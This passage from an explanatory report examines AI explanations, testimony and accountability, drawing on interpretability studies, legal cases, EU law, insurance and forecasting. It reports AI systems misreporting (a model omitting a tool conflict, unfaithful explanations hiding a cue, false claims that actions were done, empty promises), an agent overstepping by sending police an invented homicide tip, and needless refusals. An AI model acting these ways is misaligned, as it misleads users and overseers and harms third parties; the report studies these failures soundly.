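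Sometimes researchers can establish what produced a particular answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in English and another to rebuild the state from the description. They used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate technique, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported this account.

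The second technique matters because a description can identify a state without describing it correctly. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Similarly, "the man with the martini" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often made false claims about the text the model was reading, and they recommend looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other means.

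In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested whether a model's decisions and its reports about them have a common source. They trained a model to choose products for 100 invented characters with hidden preferences, such as how much one of them cared about a washing machine's noise or price. They also asked it how much weight each feature carried. Partway through training, its choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report the weights.

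The researchers then built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how faithful their reports were. They measured how much choosing and reporting relied on the same internal components. On a scale where 1 means identical reliance, the average was 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones. An auditor could use this test without reading the reports, which would help when nobody can check their content. So far it has worked only on models trained for this narrow task.

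Evidence from inside a model can also look stronger than it is. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), Eftekharizadeh told four small models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three of them then chose it 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four credited the expert in no more than 1.8% of cases. In one model, an internal pattern tracked which option the expert had named, and altering it affected the computation behind the explanation. But a pattern fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect had little to do with what the expert had said. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the explanations may use the cue, but that this is unproven.

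Researchers can therefore confirm or refute some of the reasons a model gives, usually after a lot of work on a few cases. A recruiter reading a model's assessment of an applicant has no such test. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) recommends verifying that a model's explanations reflect what caused its behaviour before treating them as evidence.

### Who gives the assurance

Even if models explained their judgments better, it would still be unclear who is responsible for what they tell people. In 2005 the philosophers Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman each defended a version of what is now called the assurance view of testimony. According to Moran, a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the listener a reason to believe it that differs from ordinary evidence. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. For example, a patient who glimpses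 her doctor's relieved face has evidence that her scan is normal, but the doctor hasn't told her so. If the doctor does tell her and is wrong, she can hold the doctor responsible for what he or she said.

The assurance view is more convincing about what a speaker owes her listener than about why the listener should believe her. Taking responsibility for a claim does not make it true, and an incompetent speaker can still give confident assurances. Defenders can reply that an assurance counts only if the speaker is competent and sincere, but then the listener's reason to believe her seems to depend largely on her reliability.

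Researchers disagree about whether a language model can assert anything in this sense. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that present models cannot, because they lack the ability to pass on knowledge as successful human assertions do. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) starts from the fact that people already form beliefs and act on what models produce. It draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who held that asserting something commits the speaker to give reasons when challenged, to update when shown to be wrong and to stay consistent. People who treat outputs as assertions should therefore apply these standards to all of them. But treating an output as an assertion does not give it a speaker who can keep these commitments. A model may withdraw a mistake when one user objects and then repeat it to the next. A reason it gives in one conversation also need not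 bind it in another, whereas Peters thought that a recruiter's reason does bind her.

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) conclude that machine "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. Robert Sparrow had opposed autonomous weapons on similar grounds, arguing that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. The 2025 conclusion seems too strong. Suppose an anonymous programmer releases a model that identifies mushrooms, and 10,000 independent checks find three errors. A forager who uses it then has good evidence about the next mushroom, even though nobody accepts responsibility for the model. Sparrow and Flenady could fairly reply that someone must at least vouch for the checks, but that person would be vouching for the model's track record, not for the individual answer.

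The developer is the most obvious candidate to give the assurance, but it has not read the answer and usually warns users that answers may be wrong. It could instead vouch for a type of answer, as a manufacturer vouches for a model of kettle. If it promised to pay compensation for every wrong answer about drug doses, the promise would be informative for the same reason as the surveyor's signature. Users could also learn from which topics the developer left out.

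A person can also take responsibility for a particular output. Jülich (2026) points out in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* that even if models cannot assert, their outputs may serve as "proxy assertions" when people authorise or adopt them. For example, Reynolds's *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) lists several Claude and GPT models as drafting and editing aids, then states that the author is responsible for all claims and errors. Similarly, a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its citations, including any that a model invented.

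### An instrument or an informant

Even if nobody vouches for an output, it may still be evidence, like the reading on a gauge. Saxena, whose view Jülich discusses, takes beliefs based on language models to be based on an instrument rather than on testimony. This view fits a system that does one well-tested job, but it fits a general chatbot less well, because a chatbot answers questions about tax, cookery and medicine, and how reliable it is on one subject is weak evidence of how reliable it is on the others.

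An instrument's reading also has to depend on the thing it measures. Reynolds compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". One is a calibrated laboratory test, and the other is a model that produces the sentence because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports. The sentence may be true in both cases, but a different sample would have changed the number only in the first. A model trained on text inherits many corrections people made before its training, but it can get new facts only through a live connection, such as a search tool or a program it can run. A user therefore has more reason to rely on code a model has run and tested than on a figure it produces without looking anything up.

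Other researchers set conditions under which a model could be a trustworthy informant. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, want models to be demonstrably competent, to make claims that others can test, and to show intellectual virtues. They work for Google, which sells such models, so Goldman's advice about interests applies to them. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, do not assume that models have beliefs or intentions. They say a system must make its limits visible, let users inspect and contest its outputs, and respect users' own knowledge and experience. An accurate system can still fail to make its limits visible if it overstates its certainty.

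A model that met these conditions would be a good source and easier to rely on appropriately. Meeting them would not, by itself, make anyone responsible for its mistakes. A nurse who contests a model's drug dose may get a different number from it, but she still needs someone with the authority to correct the system for the next patient.

Jülich argues for openness because machine verdicts may lack a responsible speaker. Journalists and experts can publish corrections, lose their reputations or face lawsuits after a mistake. A machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly accountable in these ways, so its grounds must be open to challenge from the start. In one example, a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. The chatbot may answer yes or no only if it can produce a certificate setting out the evidence, how it broke down the claim, and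 the standard it applied. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined". The citizen might accept that payments bought favourable lease terms, but ask why only payments above $500,000 count as serious. The institutions that set this threshold would have to defend it.

According to this argument, people need transparency from a machine partly because accountability is missing. The drawback is that even a very reliable chatbot would have to leave many questions undetermined. Jülich also insists that certification and responsibility cannot replace each other, since a certificate does not make anyone responsible and accepting responsibility does not provide grounds for the claim.

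### Promises that nothing can keep

Promises show the problem more plainly than factual claims, because a promise is worthless if nobody is in a position to keep it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to remind them to pay the rent tomorrow, and it replies, "I'll remind you." If the chatbot runs only when the user writes to it and has no scheduling tool, no reminder will come. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call this an empty commitment, which differs from a broken promise because the chatbot could never have kept it.

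They gave 293 requests of this kind to four open-weight models. With no tools and no information about what they could do later, the models failed in 45.9% of their replies. Most of the failures were empty commitments, and the rest were false reports that the action was already done. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its replies. Its rate was lower mainly because it told users what it could not do. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own, so its score deserves some caution. It was a stricter judge than the human annotators, and after allowing for this, the researchers put the open-weight models' failure rate at no less than 31.5%.

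The researchers also tried three remedies on the open-weight models. The table gives the failure rates, and the last column shows how much more often models with a scheduler refused requests they could have fulfilled.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Increase in needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Tell the model what it can do after its reply | 25.0% | 14.7% | 1.9 points |
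| Also tell it to use its tools or say no | 5.3% | 10.4% | 8.8 points |
| Check each reply and rewrite the bad ones | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.8 points |

Rewriting removes false promises but does not set reminders. The user learns that no reminder is coming and can set an alarm instead.

Empty commitments, such as a promise to send a reminder when no scheduler is connected, are a failure of responsibility, not opacity. Users read the promise and, in Hawley's terms, trust someone to keep a commitment that nobody has made. The company's engineers can look up whether the connected tools make a reminder possible, without understanding the model. Detecting the problem doesn't require a long track record either, since Tang and colleagues can do it from a single reply. The company can fix it by connecting a scheduler and making sure it works, or by preventing its product from making the promise.

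### Answering without knowing

A flat statement of fact also suggests that the speaker has grounds for it, but a language model can state a guess just as flatly. Testers can measure this with a guessing rate, which is how often a model guesses instead of declining when it cannot answer a question correctly.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first has a guessing rate of 60% on the other 40, so it gives 84 answers, of which 24 are wrong. The second has a guessing rate of 5%, so it gives 62 answers, of which two are wrong. Both give 60 correct answers, but 29% of the first model's answers are false, compared with 3% of the second's. A low guessing rate is not enough to make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero.

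Guessing is mainly a problem of track record. A user who knows the rates can give less weight to a confident answer from the first model without knowing how either model works. But an overall rate does not show which answers are guesses, and the user cannot tell if the model states every answer in the same tone. A warning on doubtful answers would help, even without an explanation, if someone had tested how often the warnings were right.

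## Who answers when an AI judgment is wrong (2017–2026)

A photograph of an old training slide has become a popular response to new AI products. The slide begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must "never make a management decision". In *A computer can never be held accountable*, Willison (2025) traces the photograph to a Twitter user who seems to have been the first to share it online, in February 2017, and who said it came from a 1979 internal IBM training. Someone had found the slide among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy, though branch offices often produced material that nobody archived. The slide may well be genuine, but the only evidence for its date and origin is one person's account.

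The conclusion also depends on the premise that whoever makes a decision must be the one who answers for it. Ordinary institutions don't work like this. A delivery company pays when its driver hits a parked car, and a hospital pays for a junior doctor's mistake. If a company can answer for its computer's decisions in the same way, the slide's conclusion could be false even if its first line is true.

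### Correcting a machine and answering to a person

Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, rejects the first line as well. He thinks people who share the slide mean that nobody can socially punish a computer. He agrees, but thinks punishment is only a clumsy way to get better behaviour, and that computers allow much more direct methods. A company can record everything its self-driving cars do, take them off the road and rewrite their software. Masley compares this to brain surgery on a careless driver, which would be effective but monstrous.

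Masley's main example is a Waymo self-driving car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. Everyone knew whose car it was because the company's name was on it, while human drivers who hit animals often leave before anyone can read the number plate. Masley estimates that human drivers hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance. The figure is rough, but he is probably right that people forgive human drivers more easily.

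A commenter on the essay points out that engineers can't identify the line of code that made the car hit the cat, so they can't be sure that a change will prevent the next accident. More testing would help, but opacity still makes correction harder than Masley suggests.

Correcting a system protects people from future errors but does nothing for those already harmed, as Britain's Post Office scandal shows. The software involved, Horizon, was an ordinary accounting system rather than AI. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices after Horizon reported money missing from their branches, often when none was. Repairing Horizon could not clear their names or give back what they had lost. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024, years after some of the victims had died.

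Masley's best evidence is about companies. Waymo runs its own cars and has a reputation to protect, so anyone with a complaint knows where to take it. Public agencies, by contrast, often buy systems that several firms built together. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, calls this a problem of "many hands", because so many organisations contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them accountable.

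### What accountability does for people

Accountability can deter careless mistakes, correct them, compensate the victim and acknowledge that someone did wrong. Often it does only some of these. A company can settle a lawsuit and compensate the victim without admitting fault, while a public inquiry may acknowledge the wrong without providing compensation.

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, review a list of remedies that helps explain why Masley and his critics disagree. The list distinguishes two forms of correction, redress for the person affected and a guarantee that the mistake won't happen again. If a bank's system refuses a woman a mortgage because it has confused her with someone who has the same name, reversing the refusal is redress for her, and rewriting the matching software is a guarantee for later applicants. Masley's examples all concern guarantees.

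The table shows who can supply each function.

| | The machine | Its maker | The person or organisation using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter | Only if someone designs it to weigh penalties | Yes, if errors cost it money or customers | Yes, if carelessness has a price |
| Correct | Only when someone changes it | Can repair the system for everyone | Can reverse the decision in this case |
| Compensate | No, because it owns nothing | Yes | Yes |
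| Acknowledge | It can write an apology, but the apology commits nobody | Yes | Yes |

The first entry for the machine is the most open to dispute, because Cranefield and Oren expect that designers could build software agents that take more care over tasks for which the agents might face sanctions. Such an agent would have something like a professional's reason to be careful, but a customer who lost money because of the agent would still need a person or company to pay.

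When AI software wrongly refuses someone a mortgage, the bank can reverse the refusal the same afternoon, but it may need the software company, which can't grant mortgages, to repair the program. A law that makes only one of them responsible may therefore leave either the refusal or the software uncorrected.

### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and then applied, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel.

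Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. In February 2024 he ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

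*Moffatt v. Air Canada* held the airline responsible without requiring an explanation of the chatbot. Rivers noted that the airline had not told him what kind of system it was, but he decided the case anyway. He needed to know only that the answer was wrong, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The correct policy was one click away, but Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

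The case was easy because anyone could compare the chatbot's answer with the published policy. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts, and C$812 is a weak deterrent to an airline. If the chatbot misled 1,000 customers and only one brought a claim, the error would cost Air Canada less than a dollar per customer.

### Lawyers who sign what a machine wrote

Lawyers who submit invented citations face the clearest penalties so far. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty after two lawyers filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of similar decisions. It contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

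Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. Vaquill found that 116 of the lawyers' cases were marked as leading to a professional sanction. Among those with a financial penalty or award, the median was $3,000.

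In these cases, courts assign responsibility without asking how the AI system went wrong, and usually without finding out which system it was. The database lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 cases involving American lawyers. It is enough that the lawyer signed the filing and could have looked up the cases. Paying for a specialist product is no defence. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools invented or misstated material in 17% to 33% of tests.

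Judges also consider whether lawyers take responsibility for errors. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a US appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lower if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

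It is less clear that the penalties deter anyone. The database has 207 cases involving American lawyers from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. More lawyers were probably using AI, so the rise doesn't prove that sanctions fail, but the typical penalty looks too small to have much effect on its own. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours, billable at $300 each. If one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented case, and courts catch half of these, skipping the check saves $900 per brief and leads to an average penalty of $150 per brief. The damage to a lawyer's reputation may be a stronger deterrent. Charlotin says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters" after such a mistake, even if the client wins.

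Some courts make the lawyer compensate the people who had to deal with the error. A New York judge ordered one to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The client can still lose out, because a fine does not help a defendant whose appeal was badly argued. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a murder conviction included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

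### The nearest person to blame

Lawyers can fairly answer for invented citations because they have time to check them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people who are held responsible but have much less control to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone," the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

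One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the public discussion emphasised the serious errors the pilots then made. But years of automated flying had given them little practice controlling a plane by hand at high altitude, and they suddenly had to do it with confusing instruments.

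In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to predict where she was going. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

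Vasquez was partly to blame, since she could have been watching the road. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, staying alert for hours while a machine did nearly everything. Blaming only her would give Uber little reason to design a safer test.

Elish's warning applies to any rule that makes AI acceptable by requiring a human to approve its decisions. If a hospital asks a radiologist to countersign 400 AI readings in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, even if she takes no breaks. Her signature gives the patient someone to blame but provides little evidence that the reading is right. The surveyor's signature was informative only because the surveyor could inspect the roof and refuse to sign. To make the radiologist's signature informative, the hospital would have to give her more time and let her reject readings without penalising her for slowing things down.

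### When the law asks for an explanation

People can't always tell whether a judgment about them is wrong. An Austrian woman known in court papers as CK was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit too poor. Unlike Moffatt, she had no published policy to compare the result with. The company behind the check, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, resisted telling her how it reached the score, citing trade secrets.

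The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, the court then decided CK's case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. It held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into a result. A company might tell someone how far different data would have changed the outcome, but it can't just hand over a complicated formula. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which will weigh the competing interests.

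The ruling requires an explanation but does not hold anyone accountable for a wrong score. It does connect the two, because the court wanted people to understand automated decisions so that they could exercise their right to challenge them. The court also asked for something close to a faithful explanation, since a plausible general account of such scores would not reveal, for example, that the company had used a stranger's unpaid bill. COMPAS's secret formula would have been hard to defend under this rule.

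Some legal scholars think the cause of a decision matters less. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, make much the same argument about administrative law as Babic and colleagues do about appeal courts, and think an AI system could supply the reasons that justify a decision. This works when the parties agree on the facts and dispute whether those facts justify the decision. But CK could not know whether the facts were right until she learned which ones the company had used. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) also argues that credit decisions should be justifiable, and that present methods of explaining scores are inadequate.

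Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that are based on certain high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The organisation that used the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 formally took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026, but an amending law adopted that summer postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the right will therefore have little practical reach until 2 December 2027.

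Even after that date, many existing systems may be exempt. The amending law, published by the Council of the EU (2026), applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly from then on. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring system without having to provide Article 86 explanations, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

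Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out. The ruling in CK's case already covers many fully automated decisions, so the article mainly extends the right to decisions in which a person took part. A European defendant in Eric Loomis's position would be an example, since the Act lists some AI systems used by courts as high-risk.

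Article 86 is in a part of the Act headed "Remedies", but the only remedy it provides is an explanation. Someone who learns that a decision was wrong must use another law to get it reversed or to claim compensation. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, describe transparency without accountability as "publication without consequence". They reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that researchers measure errors and bias but rarely measure whether anyone gets redress.

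### When the law makes someone pay

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. A victim normally has to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult if nobody can follow how the system works. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The proposal was mainly about responsibility, and its disclosure rules were there only to help establish it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

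A revised Product Liability Directive survived, and EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that go on sale after that date and treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim must show that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that anyone was careless.

This directive also assigns responsibility, and it shifts some of the burden of opacity from the victim to the manufacturer. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it. A company may therefore lose a case that it would have won if it could explain its own system.

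The directive also addresses part of Matthias's argument that a responsibility gap arises because makers lose control over machines that learn. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale if they come from software updates or other things under its control.

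A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a wrong judgment alone does not prove a defect. Suppose an AI system misses 5 of every 100 cancers and a good radiologist misses 10. A woman whose cancer the system missed might lose her case, because a system that outperforms radiologists could easily be as safe as people are entitled to expect. She would then go uncompensated for a mistake that nobody could reasonably have prevented. A state that wanted to compensate her could set up a fund that pays without requiring proof of a defect, as many countries have done for rare vaccine injuries.

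The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses such as an unfair loan refusal. The right to an explanation under Article 86 includes credit decisions but not ordinary medical diagnosis, because the Act regulates medical devices under a separate list. So the woman with the missed cancer may get compensation but no explanation, and the rejected borrower may get only an explanation. Data protection law fills some of the gaps, for example by allowing claims for harm caused by unlawful use of personal data.

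### Risks that insurers will not take

A right to compensation is worth little if the company responsible can't pay, so many victims depend on its insurance. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some policies. From January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, also offered insurers clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI in general liability policies.

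These exclusions leave the cost with the company that made or used the AI system, without requiring an explanation or changing who is legally responsible. That could make large companies more careful, but a small one might go bankrupt and leave the victim with nothing.

Opacity is one of the reasons insurers give. An underwriter at Mosaic, a specialist insurer, told the Financial Times that language models were "too much of a black box". But insurers cover surgeons and lawyers without following their reasoning, because they can estimate the cost of mistakes from decades of claims. Munich Re has sold insurance against AI errors since 2018, and tests each system before covering it. This suggests that insurers need a record of past performance more than an explanation of the reasoning.

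They also worry that one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a £100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about £10 million a year and will rarely pay more than £12 million. If all the companies use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the average is still £10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and £1 billion in about one year out of 100. The insurer could learn little about that risk from ten years without a claim.

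### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). One page was from the police and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

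The model's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not from filling in forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. That was 72 days after the model sent it, and the police had not noticed it either. The company published an account on 9 October, 83 days after the event, and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring worked. The police called the delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

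Anthropic took responsibility for the tip by acknowledging it and changing its tests, but only after a long delay. The case supports Masley's claim that companies can record what machines do and quickly restrict them. But those records protect people only once someone reviews them. If the tip had reached a detective, the police might have spent more than two months on a false lead before Anthropic found the mistake.

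A person who did the same thing could be prosecuted, because knowingly giving police made-up information about an offence is a crime in Pennsylvania. Nobody could sensibly prosecute the model, and no one at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, so there may be no one to hold criminally responsible. Accountability could still serve its other functions, because Anthropic had chosen the task, written the instructions and connected the model to the internet.

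The tip read like a message from a witness, and only Anthropic had the logs connecting it to a test. The police didn't know that a machine was involved, so better explanations of the model's reasoning would not have helped them, though they might have helped Anthropic prevent a repeat. Waymo's cars carry the company's name, so a cat's owner knows whom to call. If every form submitted by an AI agent had carried a similar label, with the operator's name and a contact address, the police would have known whom to ask on the first day.

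## Weather models, forecasting contests and computer-checked proofs (2025–2026)

The Philadelphia police had little evidence besides the message itself, so its sender mattered a great deal. The origin of an AI judgment matters less when people can compare the judgment with the facts. People can check a hurricane forecast within days and a contest forecast usually within months, and a computer can check a mathematical proof before anyone uses it.

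| | Hurricane forecasts | Forecasting contests | Mathematical proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people cannot follow | How the model predicts a storm's path | How a bot reaches its probability | How the system found the proof, and often the proof itself |
| Track record | Two seasons of forecasts | Several seasons of scored questions | Hardly needed |
| Who answers for errors | The agency that issues the forecast | Usually nobody | Whoever publishes the proof under their name |
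| When people can check the output | Within days | After the event, over many questions | Before relying on it |
| How far people rely on it | Specialists combine it with other models | Some skilled forecasters regard the best bots as near equals | Experts accept proofs they have not yet understood |

### A hurricane model that beats the official forecast

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts its specialists consult, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Older "dynamical" models solve equations for how air and heat move, so meteorologists know which physical laws the models apply. DeepMind's model learned patterns from large amounts of data, and nobody can explain in comparable terms why it predicts that a storm will head towards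 one stretch of coast rather than another.

DeepMind's hurricane model has an excellent record. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compares forecasts with storms' actual paths up to 6 September and finds that the model's five-day errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the center's official forecasts. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

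The record is smaller than the number of forecasts suggests, because each storm produces many forecasts whose errors are related. It also applies only to particular tasks. DeepMind's model did no better than the official forecast at predicting a storm's strength. An AI model from Europe's main forecasting centre predicted storms' paths well in 2025, but its strength predictions were worse than a simple estimate from past averages.

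The National Hurricane Center's five-day forecasts would probably have been more accurate if it had copied DeepMind's. It doesn't do so partly because models' predictions can change sharply every six or twelve hours. Suppose a town needs two days to evacuate, and a model's morning forecast shows a direct hit, its afternoon forecast a miss and its night forecast a hit again. A mayor who followed every update would order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. The center therefore adjusts its forecasts gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy.

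DeepMind's model had the smallest overall errors for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, but its forecasts jumped around at first. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner. Forecasters also smooth out jumps in physics-based models, so opacity isn't the reason they are cautious about jumps in DeepMind's. They also have information that a model may lack. Dan Brown, who runs the center's operations division, told AFP that an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to work out a storm's current structure.

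Specialists rely on the model mainly because of its record, but most people in a storm's path have never seen that record. They get their warning from a public agency that has a duty to issue it and defend it afterwards. This duty does not guarantee compensation. In 1986 a US appeals court overturned a $1.25 million award to the families of lobstermen who had drowned in a storm that government forecasters missed. People may trust the agency because it answers publicly for its forecasts, or just because it is familiar and usually right. Nobody has tested whether they would evacuate as readily if the same warning came from Google alone.

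### Bots with a record and nothing to lose

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which people and AI systems, known as bots, give probabilities for future events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

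where both probabilities are for what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The last column converts each average score into an example in which the professionals gave 80% to something that then happened.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if professionals gave 80% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
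| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 93.5% of the time. The summer result is therefore a statistical tie, though four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

Other contests had similar results. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, AI systems finished first and second in September, according to AFP. Bots cannot win prizes in that contest.

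These bots are almost the reverse of Tetlock's political pundits, who had audiences but no public record. The bots' record has changed at least one expert's mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. He has been working with an AI forecasting company, which is a reason to discount his opinion, but readers can check the public leaderboard themselves.

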